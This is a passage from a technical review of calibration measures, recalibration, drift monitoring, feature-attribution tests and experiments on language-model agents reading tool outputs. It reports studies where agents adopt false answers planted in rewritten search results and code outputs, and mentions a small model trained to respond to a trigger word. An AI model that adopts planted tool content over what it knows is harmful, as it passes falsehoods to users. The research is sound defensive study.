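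Rossellini and colleagues defend the proviso by pointing out that nobody takes an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari and colleagues object that the proviso leaves out some ways a model can be wrong. They keep the guarantee for all reinterpretations by having the reader round the stated probability and act on the rounded value. Many cases then share each value, so a reinterpretation chosen in hindsight can't fit every outcome separately.

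The simplest version uses binned expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sets the number of bins near the cube root of the sample size (10 for 1,000 cases), and the reader rounds predictions down to the same grid. The reader's loss is then at most twice the binned ECE. But with ten bins, predictions of 1% and 5% both round to 0%, so a plant concerned with rare failures loses most of what the model offers.

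The soft-binned calibration decision loss rounds each forecast up or down to a grid point at random, with probabilities that preserve the average. On a grid of eighths, a 5% forecast becomes 12.5% with a 40% chance and 0% otherwise. The measure approximates the worst loss any reader could suffer from using the rounded forecasts, on a grid whose spacing is about equal to that loss. A reader who rounds the same way has a swap regret of at most four times the measure, as a share of the payoff range.

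| Measure | Readers it covers | Error in estimating it from T cases |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss on exact probabilities | all | does not shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | those who never read a higher number as a lower risk | T^(−1/2) |
| Binned ECE | all who round | T^(−1/3) |
| Soft-binned loss | all who round | T^(−1/2) × log T |

These rates leave out constant factors. With 100 times as much data, an error of order T^(−1/2) falls to a tenth, while one of order T^(−1/3) falls only to about a fifth. Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure with the full guarantee can do better than T^(−1/2).

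They fitted a simple model to 500 simulated cases and estimated each measure on 1,000 others. The soft-binned loss varied least from sample to sample in most settings. They then compared the measures with the swap regret of a reader whose threshold was 35%. For the fitted model, cutoff error, binned ECE and the soft-binned loss all tracked the regret. When they reversed the model's predictions, so that high numbers meant low risk, binned ECE still tracked the regret closely and the soft-binned loss tracked it moderately, but cutoff error no longer tracked it.

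The limits on loss are loose for rare events. The soft-binned loss was 0.016 on nearly calibrated forecasts. For a plant with €10,000 at stake, a limit of four times that value allows a loss of €640 per pump, more than the €500 expected cost of waiting at a 5% risk. A plant that knows its own threshold can check calibration better by counting failures among the pumps whose stated risk is just below it. The general measures are for suppliers who don't know their readers. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another general measure, rankECE, as both testable and actionable.

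### Recalibration

If a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are inaccurate, engineers can often correct them without retraining the model. They use one held-out set to fit a function that maps the model's probabilities to corrected ones, then check the result on another.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a single number, the temperature, which the engineers choose to minimize log loss. A temperature of 2 turns 95% into 81% and 5% into 19%, which suits a model whose high probabilities are too high and whose low ones are too low. Temperature scaling doesn't suit the model in the table, because the temperature that would raise 5% to the correct 15% would also raise 1% to 6%, and 20% to 31%, where the observed rate is 22%. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can shift every probability up or down.

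Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability never means a lower risk. It merges neighbouring groups until the observed rates no longer fall as the stated probabilities rise. In the table the rates already rise, so the corrected values are the observed rates of 1.3%, 15% and 22%. The pumps at 2% and 8% all become 5%. Rossellini and colleagues prove a limit on the cutoff error left after isotonic regression on a finite sample. For Platt scaling they construct a case in which some cutoff error remains however much data the engineers have. Isotonic regression needs more data because it is more flexible. The corrected 15%, for example, rests on 45 failures and has a standard error of 2 points.

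### Audits of table and time-series models

Agents can now call foundation models pretrained on many datasets to make predictions for a new table or time series without further training. Many of these models return quantiles or a full distribution.

Models for tabular data are well calibrated on average. *TabPFN* (2025) tested the model of that name on five regression datasets, and its 95% intervals covered between 93.9% and 96.8% of outcomes. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tested such models on ten-class classification, using features extracted by other neural networks. The best had an ECE of 0.019, against 0.037 for the best classical method.

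*TabReliBench* is much larger, with 11 foundation models, 160 classification datasets and 81 regression datasets. Zhao and colleagues found that the foundation models had coverage close to 90% without any correction, and narrower intervals than the classical methods. Worst-slab coverage was lower than average coverage for every model, though only slightly for three of them. Nine forms of conformal correction, including several that adapt to the input, did not consistently close the gap. They helped most with BART, an older statistical method whose intervals were too wide before correction.

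Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration on the regression datasets. Coverage errors were larger where there were few training cases, or few per feature, while inaccurate predictions were associated with different conditions. The benchmark excludes time series and splits each dataset at random, so its results apply to new pumps from the same fleet but don't show how well a model works as the fleet changes.

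Time-series models also look well calibrated on average. Adler and colleagues tested five of them on six datasets and found calibration errors close to or below 0.05 on all but one, a set of monthly patent counts on which every method did poorly. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) then examined 14 models on 55 dataset configurations and found that such averages can hide errors at individual forecast steps. A forecast covers several future steps, and the usual calibration error pools them. If a 90% quantile lies above 80% of outcomes on day 1 and 100% on day 7, the pooled figure is a perfect 90%. The models' pooled errors ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, and measuring each step separately gave errors 40% higher on average.

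The audit also grouped forecasts by predicted value. One model's 10% quantile for air pollution should have had 10% of outcomes below it, but when the model predicted a pollution peak, 27% fell below. When a model of Seattle traffic speeds predicted congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90% quantile, instead of 10%. Errors in the opposite direction for other forecasts cancelled these out in the average. A maintenance agent would have the same problem if a model's quantiles were correct on average across the fleet but wrong for the pumps with the shortest predicted lives, which are the ones it acts on.

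Relabelling the quantiles once for all forecasts, as isotonic regression does, can't repair this, because it moves every step and every forecast in the same direction. The audit proves that the average error per step can't fall below half of what pooling had hidden. In practice, isotonic recalibration cut the pooled error by 37%, but it cut the error measured separately by step and predicted value by only 15%. It reduced the error per step for 62% of the combinations of model and dataset, so it can also do harm. The largest gains came where the original errors were worst. For daily Seattle traffic, for example, one model's 90% intervals covered 77% of outcomes before recalibration and 91% after.

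The choice of measure also affects how models compare. The developers' report on *Chronos-2* (2026) compares coverage error on central intervals of 90%, 95% and 98%, and Chronos-2 has the lowest error in 23 of 24 comparisons. In the independent audit, which used the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, several rivals had smaller errors than Chronos-2, including an earlier Chronos model.

### Typed decision models

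Typed decision models are language models that take a description of a situation and a list of allowed answers, and return a probability for each answer instead of generating text. This suits software that routes requests or approves an agent's actions. Delaunay (2026) audited seven of these models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*

Alongside the probabilities, a request returns a separate "confidence". Delaunay found that Ollama, the software that ran the models, computes it from the top probability and the number of answers K:

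confidence = (top probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Ollama's confidence score is calculated from the probabilities, so it adds no information to them, and it isn't the chance that the answer is right. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the score is 0.844. An earlier version of Ollama used a formula based on entropy, which gives 0.632 for the same answer. A program with a cut-off of 0.8 would have treated this answer differently after the update, although the model hadn't changed.

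The confidence becomes misleading when a program merges answers. Suppose a model assigns a pump probabilities of 0.40 for "healthy", 0.30 for "bearing wear" and 0.30 for "seal leak", and the agent only needs to know whether the pump will fail. The probability of failure is 0.60, but the confidence is 0.10, because the software computed it from the 0.40 for "healthy". Delaunay observed this on a benchmark of sentence pairs that required merging two of three answers. For all seven models, the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the merged probability did.

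Each dataset in the audit has 300 cases, too few to rank models with similar ECEs. The two best models on one dataset had ECEs of 0.024 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.05) and 0.029 (0.02 to 0.06). Larger differences were clear, such as those for two models with fewer than a billion parameters, which had ECEs of about 0.04 and 0.05 on ordinary sentence pairs and about 0.18 on pairs designed so that shortcuts such as matching words fail. Temperature scaling, fitted on cases from the same dataset, reduced one of these higher ECEs from 0.189 to 0.037. On another dataset, it raised a general-purpose language model's ECE from 0.093 to 0.144, because the model wrote out its probabilities and used only a few distinct values. Platt scaling reduced that model's ECE to 0.007.

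The wording of the question affected calibration as much as the choice of model did. When asked whether a patient needed "immediate care", most models answered "yes" for urgent cases that the answer key marked "no". One model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.269 to 0.070 when the question stated which cases counted. The model with the lowest ECE on the original question (0.025) answered "no" for 85% of patients and missed two-thirds of the emergencies.

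Asking two questions in one request also changed up to 15% of one model's answers to a multiple-choice question. A calibration test therefore applies only to the wording, question grouping and software version the tester used.

### Drift after the test

In the time-series audit, recalibration fitted on randomly chosen forecast windows reduced the pooled error by 67%. The reduction was only 37% when the recalibration was fitted on the earliest windows, as a plant would have to do. Because calibration goes out of date, a random split of old records makes recalibration look more effective than it would be in use. Engineers should test on the most recent period instead.

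Operators can keep counting misses, the outcomes that fall outside the predicted interval, once the model is in use. If 90% intervals are correct, 17 or more of 100 outcomes will be misses about 2% of the time. If true coverage has dropped to 80%, this happens about 81% of the time. An alarm set at 17 misses is therefore useful, but a plant that checks 100 new outcomes every month has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

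Counting misses requires outcomes, which may take months to arrive. A detector for unusual inputs can warn immediately, but many input changes don't hurt accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies this problem for two table models, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets where the effect of the shift on accuracy ranges from catastrophic to benign. It compares detectors at a threshold that gives 5% false positives, which at a plant with 200 pumps would flag about ten ordinary pumps in every round of predictions.

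Intervals can also adjust themselves. In adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, the error rate used to build the next interval changes after every outcome:

new rate = old rate + γ × (0.1 − miss)

After each outcome, the error rate used to set the next interval is updated by rate ← rate + γ(0.1 − miss), where 0.1 is the target error rate and miss is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it didn't. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate by 4.5 points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.5 points. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the rate settles only when one interval in ten misses. The rate can't drift far, because below 0 the interval is unlimited and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and must miss. After 1,000 outcomes, the share of misses is therefore within 2 points of 10%, however the data change.

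That coverage is an average over time, so a run of very wide intervals can make up for a run of narrow ones that missed. For remaining life, the plant cannot tell whether an interval missed until the pump fails or outlasts it. With an interval of 26 to 54 days, correction for a change in the seals would begin weeks later.

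## What tests of feature attributions have found

Engineers can compare a stated probability with whether pumps fail, but those outcomes don't show whether vibration really contributed +4 points to the model's output. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly by scrambling the model, deleting the inputs listed in the attribution, comparing several methods, building models whose reasons they already know, or repeating the calculation.

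### Scrambling the model

In early work on image classifiers, researchers often judged attributions by eye. The methods gave each pixel a number and displayed the numbers as a heatmap, called a saliency map, which looked right if, for example, it highlighted the bird in a photo of a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't depend on how the maps look. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map each time. The second trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps stay the same after either change, they can't describe what the model learned.

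The plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes for a small change in each pixel, passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed when the weights did, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Integrated Gradients maps still showed a recognizable bird after several layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. With signs included, however, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the outline of the image remains visible even when the gradients are noise.

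Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, traced some of these failures to the choice of images. If a photo contains one centred object, an untrained network may respond mainly to that object too, so similar maps for the trained and untrained networks don't prove that the method ignores the model. They made composite images from two photos, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photo for the trained network and both photos for the untrained one, so it passed the check. They concluded that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

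SHAP usually passes tests that check whether an attribution changes when the model's weights are randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to the randomization, including a version of SHAP for neural networks. Passing shows only that the attribution depends on the model. An attribution that wrongly credited temperature for the effect of vibration would also change if the weights were randomized.

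### Deleting the features an attribution names

If vibration has the largest attribution, replacing the vibration reading should move the prediction more than replacing a lower-ranked one. Testers therefore delete features in order of attribution and record how fast the prediction falls. They also keep only the top features and check how well those preserve the prediction.

As with interventional removal, the altered record may be unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and others showing that a model's poor performance on such inputs can entirely account for an apparently good test result. Retraining the model without the deleted features avoids this problem, but it requires a new training run for every test and examines a different model. If temperature always duplicates vibration, a model retrained without vibration will use temperature instead and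 lose no accuracy. Vibration will then seem unimportant, even if the original model used only vibration.

Deletion tests also favour methods that fill in missing values the same way the test does. This may be one reason why, in other work that Sarpong and Commey describe, the method that ranks highest on one such measure often ranks lowest on another.

### Comparing methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods conflict. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the attribution values could not be compared across methods.

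Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on two tables of personal data, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. One table came from COMPAS, a system that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on that table, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on fewer than a tenth of the positions in their rankings of the top 11 words.

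Lists of top features overlapped more, but this means little for the COMPAS data, which has only seven features. Any two top-five lists must share at least three of them, and two lists drawn at random would share 3.6 on average.

The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

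Some of this conflict arises because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that returns 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1, the output is 0.99 above its value at x = 0, so Integrated Gradients attributes 0.99 to x. The curve is almost flat there, so the gradient is 0.03. Both numbers are correct, but only the gradient describes what a small change in x would do. The data of Krishna and colleagues fit this explanation, because plain gradients agreed with smoothed gradients, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Sarpong and Commey recommend calling two methods inconsistent only after checking that they explain the same output, that they use the same baseline and removal rule, and that sampling error is small.

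Attribution methods with similar aims give different results. LIME perturbs an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. The study suggests combining the two methods' feature lists as sets instead of averaging their scores. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that attribution methods agree more, though methods that agree can still both be wrong.

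### Measuring effects inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement between attribution methods is a sign of accuracy. They used GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder, which converts the model's internal state into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained a small neural network to predict from 116 of these features whether a film review was positive, and attributed the network's output to the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. Then they increased the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

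The three methods' feature rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none differed reliably from zero. So even when the three methods agreed on a feature's importance, they gave little information about what the feature did in GPT-2.

The experiment puts SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage, because the attributions explained the small classifier while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2. A feature can help the classifier recognize a positive review without affecting GPT-2's next word. The study also covers only one layer of one model on one task.

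In a second experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, then tested whether attributions identified the internal features that had changed. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 for added clauses but 0.52, close to guessing, for deleted words, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion has a small effect on each of many features.

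### Planting a known cause

Researchers can know what a model relies on by building it themselves. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and measured how far several methods' attributions were from the known answer.

When the model was a weighted sum of its inputs, every method was almost exactly right. Errors appeared when one input cancelled the effect of another. In a medical model, for example, a normal temperature might lower the predicted risk unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The cancellation made the gradients zero, so gradient-based methods assigned zero attribution to both features, and their mean squared error was 0.175. The error was 0.055 for Shapley value sampling, which adds features in random orders, and 0.470 for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression.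 Since both methods estimate the same values, the gap probably comes from the estimation and not from Shapley's formula.

The tests also exposed a fault in Captum, a widely used attribution library. Its version of the DeepLIFT method gave large attributions to inputs that had no effect on the prediction, because it applied a normalization step in the wrong place. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error to zero.

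Attributions did well at revealing a shortcut. Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers to recognize shapes on textured backgrounds. The background gave no clue to the shape in one dataset but often did in another. For a convolutional network, a common type of image model, about 95% of the attribution fell on the shape with the first dataset and about 50% with the second. The network that relied on backgrounds scored 93% on its own test set and the other scored 86%, so test accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The contrast was weaker for a vision transformer, at about 70% against 50–58%.

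Attribution methods did worse on language models. Lee and colleagues trained a small one to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In a version that responded very reliably, deleting one word at a time gave the trigger word all the credit, while Shapley value sampling gave it 67%, KernelSHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. In a version that responded less reliably but kept more of its other abilities, no method gave the trigger more than 8%. Part of that drop may be accurate, because the less reliable version may have been responding to other words too.

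A test with a planted cause still needs a rule for how much credit that cause deserves. Lee and colleagues calculate the right answer by setting inputs to a reference value, usually 0, so a method with a different baseline could score badly without being wrong. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that the weights written into a formula don't determine the right credit either, because a feature's contribution in a non-linear model varies from case to case. It proposes calculating the answer by intervening on the features. A method that succeeds on a small hand-built network may still fail on a large trained one.

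### Asking a language model for its reasons

When the predictor is a language model, a reader can ask it which features mattered. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested such answers from four open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models estimated probabilities from three financial tables, covering company bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences, and said whether each feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect. The study compared these answers with the direction that SHAP values showed over 250 cases per table.

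The answers matched for 25% to 57% of features on average, depending on the model and the wording of the question, while guessing would give 33%. Only Gemma-2-9B reached 50%, and asking it for a short rationale with each answer raised its agreement to 57%. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues suspect that the models judge features by their names, so that a word like "profit" suggests a good outcome regardless of how the model uses the number.

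A related paper, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), examined two features in a loan dataset and found milder disagreement between the models' explanations and their SHAP values. All three language models generated explanations that linked a higher debt-to-income ratio to a lower chance of repayment. The SHAP values were consistent with this for two of the models, but for Gemma-2-9B they suggested the opposite at high ratios.

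Both papers are limited because they compared SHAP values with answers about each feature in general, not about the reasons for a particular prediction, and the SHAP values came from only four random feature orders per case. The models also predicted poorly, and newer models may describe themselves better. On this evidence, a language model's statement that "high vibration raised the risk" needs checking, which can be done by changing the vibration reading and running the model again.

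### Repeating the run

Repeating an attribution can show that it is unreliable even when the right answer is unknown, though a stable attribution may still be wrong. Attributions vary because of sampling inside the method and, separately, randomness in training the model.

For tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm calculates exact Shapley values, so there is no sampling error. For other models, the top-ranked feature is often more stable than the rest of the ranking. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports running KernelSHAP five times on each prediction of a neural network for tabular data. On two datasets, the top feature stayed first in 96–97% of the results. On a third, a consumer credit dataset, it stayed first in only 70%, or 80% with better-chosen background data. A measure of distance between whole attribution vectors showed almost no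 instability in any of the credit results, although the set of top three features changed often. A supplier that reports only such a distance can make an unstable ranking look stable.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than KernelSHAP. The study also rounded age into bands without changing the classifier. The predicted class changed for at most 6% of people, but for 45% to 94% of people, SHAP's attribution to age changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. Neither attribution is an error, because the rounding changes the input that SHAP explains, but a reader needs to know about the bands to interpret the attribution.

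Retraining a model can change its feature attributions even when sampling doesn't. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), researchers trained each type of model with 20 random seeds and compared the overall SHAP rankings of 47 features. Two training runs of a tree ensemble typically shared four or five of their top five features, and two runs of a neural network shared two or three. Models of different types shared about three. The model types looked much more alike when compared by correlation over the full ranking, because most of the 47 features hardly mattered in any of them.

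Caraker and colleagues measured how often pairs of features swap places in attribution rankings. They trained 50 models on the same data with different seeds and evaluated them on the same test set. The order was unstable for 23% of the pairs, and in the worst case either order was equally likely. When the test set also varied, the share of unstable pairs rose to 37%.

### What a reader can take from one attribution

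Suppose the maintenance agent receives only "vibration +4, bearing temperature +1, recent service −2" from one method. It can reasonably conclude that vibration was among the inputs that mattered most to this prediction, especially if the model is a tree ensemble. It has much less reason to trust the ranking of temperature and service, or to conclude that an unlisted feature had no effect on the prediction.

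An attribution's sign depends on the baseline, so it is less reliable than it looks. Sarpong and Commey cite a case where switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign for most features. Without a stated baseline, the agent shouldn't tell a technician that high vibration raised the risk. Even with one, the sign doesn't show that reducing vibration would lower the risk. Developers can also make attributions hide what a model relies on, so a harmless-looking list from a supplier with a stake in the result is weak evidence of what the model uses.

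Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for research papers that report attributions. Several of its items would help the agent directly:

- the method, and whether its values are exact or estimated
- the output it explains, such as a probability or log-odds, since Delaunay's audit found that this choice affects which planted rules SHAP recovers
- the definition of each feature, including any rounding or grouping
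- the baseline and the rule for removing features
- the random seeds, if the values are estimated, and a measure of the result's stability

The agent also needs to know whether a ranking stays the same after retraining, which the checklist doesn't cover. A short record for this pump might read "exact interventional SHAP on failure probability; baseline 1,000 pumps from the training data; vibration first in 19 of 20 retrained models; temperature and service in changing order". The agent could then name vibration in its work order, leave out the ranking of the other two, and compare the attribution with last month's only if both used the same baseline.

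## Experiments with language-model agents as readers

Researchers have to observe what a language-model agent does with a number it receives, because no code determines it. Their experiments test what Kim calls integration quality, and many use models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026.

### Agents that copy the prediction

Wang and Vemuri had agents sort research papers into 40 subject classes. Each agent could call a graph neural network, which classifies a paper from its features and those of the papers linked to it by citation. One type of call returned a class and a confidence score. Another type returned the warning score, which the prompt described as higher when the network was more likely to be wrong. The agent could make up to six calls per paper.

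With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, the agent's answer matched the network's class for 97.6% to 99.2% of papers, depending on the group. For 83% of papers, the agent made one call to retrieve the class and did not request the warning. Its answers matched those it gave without the tool only 17% to 37% of the time.

Copying still gave the agent better results than its own judgement would have. The table gives accuracy for papers grouped by the share of their neighbours in the same class.

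| Neighbours in the same class | Agent with network | Network alone | Agent without tools | Agent with neighbours' classes | Any of the three agents right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 16% | 13% | 41% |
| 30–70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 40% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 81% | 93% |

Two other models of the same size, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the network on only 53% and 60% of papers. Disagreeing with it made them less accurate. They were right on 32% and 36% of papers, compared with 49% for the network alone.

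Wang and Vemuri measure the loss from copying as the gap between the first column and the last, which averages 17.5 percentage points. This gap overstates what a more sceptical agent could gain. The last column counts a paper as solved if any of the three agents got it right, even by luck. The agent with the network also could not look up the neighbours' classes, because a different agent had that tool.

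They then estimated how much of the gap a routing rule could close using four signals available at prediction time: the network's confidence, the number of neighbours, how much the neighbours' known classes agree with each other, and how much they disagree with the network. For each paper, the more successful method found the 31 most similar papers from other runs and chose the agent that had done best on them. This raised accuracy from 48.1% to 53.7%, while a cruder grouping reached 50.8%, closing between a sixth and a third of the gap. On a second dataset, a network of Wikipedia articles, the signals closed 12% to 14% of the gap. The four signals do not include the warning score, so the experiment does not show whether an agent that asked for it would have done better.

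The prompt told agents to consult tools before answering, so the 83% describes agents that followed an instruction and stopped at the first result. Even so, a warning that requires a second call will often go unread, and a supplier can avoid this by putting the warning in the same response as the prediction.

### What a reliability label changes

A label that the agent receives may still have little effect on its answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models web search and rewrote the results to support a false answer, for example that Olaf Scholz is still the German chancellor. The models adopted the false answer in 68.0% of the runs in which it reached them. On questions they could answer correctly without searching, they adopted it 56.4% of the time.

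For six of the models, the researchers then attached a reliability label to every search result and told the model to consider it. They repeated the test without that instruction. All the search results were false, whatever their label.

| Label on the false results | Adopted, told to consider the label | Adopted, not told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Low | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| High | 74.9% | 74.6% |
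| 0.10 | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| 0.50 | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% | 75.8% |

The gap between "High" and "Low" was 4.6 points, and it held up among questions where the false answer appeared under both labels. The gap between 0.95 and 0.10 was 2.2 points, which was not distinguishable from chance after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the instruction, no label had a reliable effect.

An agent that took 0.10 to mean a 10% chance of being right should have reacted much more strongly, because the six models answer about 53% of these questions correctly from memory. However, the label came with no definition, and the models had no record of how often results marked 0.10 had been right. The experiment also put labels only on false results, so it can't show whether a "Low" label would make agents reject true ones, which is the risk a supplier would worry about.

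In another task, where models ran code to solve arithmetic problems, adoption depended much more on how the false content reached the model. The experimenters multiplied every number in the code's output by a constant, and the six models adopted the wrong number in 40.2% of runs. When a user's message stated the same wrong number, they adopted it in 1.8%. For search results, the rates for the two routes were similar, at 75.4% and 77.4%. Part of the contrast in arithmetic probably comes from the prompt, which told the model to use the code tool. To learn how its agent treats a 5% failure probability, a plant therefore has to supply that probability through the same tool call that the agent will use in practice.

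### Instructions to check

Yang and colleagues also tried three instructions on the same six models. The instructions were to compare the result with what the model already knew, to run one different follow-up check if the two conflicted, and to disclose any conflict in the answer.

| Instruction | False search results adopted | True search results: accuracy | False code output adopted | True code output: accuracy |
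|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

Comparing reduced adoption of false search results the most but also made the models less likely to accept true ones. Almost all of the resulting loss in accuracy came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with true results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The instruction to verify caused no such loss on average, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. Its effect varied widely. It halved GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false code output, from 60.4% to 31.3%, but changed nothing for Gemma-4-31B.

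Verification was harder in this test than it would usually be in a plant. The experimenters rewrote every search result to contain the same false answer and scaled every code output by the same factor, so a follow-up check through the same tool could only confirm the error. The models had to rely on memory or mental arithmetic instead. A maintenance agent that doubts a failure probability can read the raw vibration data or ask a technician to listen to the pump. The experiment therefore probably understates the benefit of checking against an independent source, but it fairly represents checks that repeat the same call.

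Four larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, took a shorter version of the search test with 90 questions and no labels or extra instructions. They adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of runs. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the false answer 33% to 40% of the time. The intervals around these figures are wide (14% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 5), so the test can't rank the four models, but it shows that the problem extends beyond small models.

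### Giving an agent another model's attributions

A reliability label doesn't explain why a prediction might be wrong, but a feature attribution might. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this on hospital records by asking Qwen2.5-7B whether each of 300 patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Some prompts included the five features with the largest SHAP values, along with the size and sign of each value. These values came from XGBoost, a tree ensemble trained on 8,000 other admissions. Some prompts included four solved examples.

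| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Same top feature as XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record only | 49.0% | 0.856 | 2.3% |
| With SHAP features | 52.0% | 0.856 | 37.7% |
| With solved examples | 68.3% | 0.937 | 1.0% |
| With both | 75.3% | 0.939 | 82.0% |

XGBoost alone was right for 82.3% of the patients. The language model, given only the patient record, identified none of the patients who would develop the injury. Adding the attributions changed the reasons it listed far more than its predictions, which were correct for only nine more of the 300 patients. Dasula and colleagues call this shallow adoption. With examples in the prompt, adding the attributions led to 21 more correct predictions.

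Some of that gain may come from the SHAP values revealing XGBoost's prediction. SHAP values are additive, so the five largest, with their signs, indicate roughly what XGBoost predicted. Dasula and colleagues acknowledge that the features may leak the answer. None of the four prompts included XGBoost's probability itself, which is the obvious comparison. An agent that copied XGBoost's answer would have beaten the best prompt by seven points.

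The language model trailed XGBoost most where XGBoost was most confident. For the 105 patients on whom XGBoost's confidence was above 0.85, XGBoost was right 99.0% of the time and the language model, given examples but no attributions, 64.8%. When XGBoost's confidence was between 0.70 and 0.85, the two were about equally accurate, at 73.1% for XGBoost and 73.8% for the language model. Below 0.70, XGBoost led by 20 points. Switching to the language model in the middle band would therefore have gained about one patient. The language model was right and XGBoost wrong for only nine patients, so even choosing the better model for every patient would have given an accuracy of 85.3%.

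The language model's stated confidence depended on the form of the prompt and hardly at all on accuracy. Dasula and colleagues replaced it with an outside estimate of whether the language model was right, computed from both models' confidence and the overlap between their feature lists. They report the ECE and the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing). The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.254 and an AUROC of 0.533. A logistic regression cut the ECE to 0.043 but had an AUROC of only 0.551, so it was close to giving every patient the average accuracy. A small tree ensemble had an ECE of 0.080 and an AUROC of 0.710, so an agent could use its scores to choose which answers to check. The researchers fitted both by cross-validation on the same 300 patients, so the figures need confirming on a larger sample.

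### Attributions rewritten as prose

Several groups now have a language model turn SHAP values into a paragraph, which can introduce errors that weren't in the values. A reversed sign is the most obvious risk, but models seem to copy signs easily. When Dasula and colleagues put the SHAP features in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B listed the same sign as XGBoost for 99.9% of the features they had in common without examples, and for all of them with examples. Without SHAP features in the prompt, the signs matched 60% of the time without examples and 44% with them. The model gave these signs in a structured list, and a paragraph leaves more room for mistakes.

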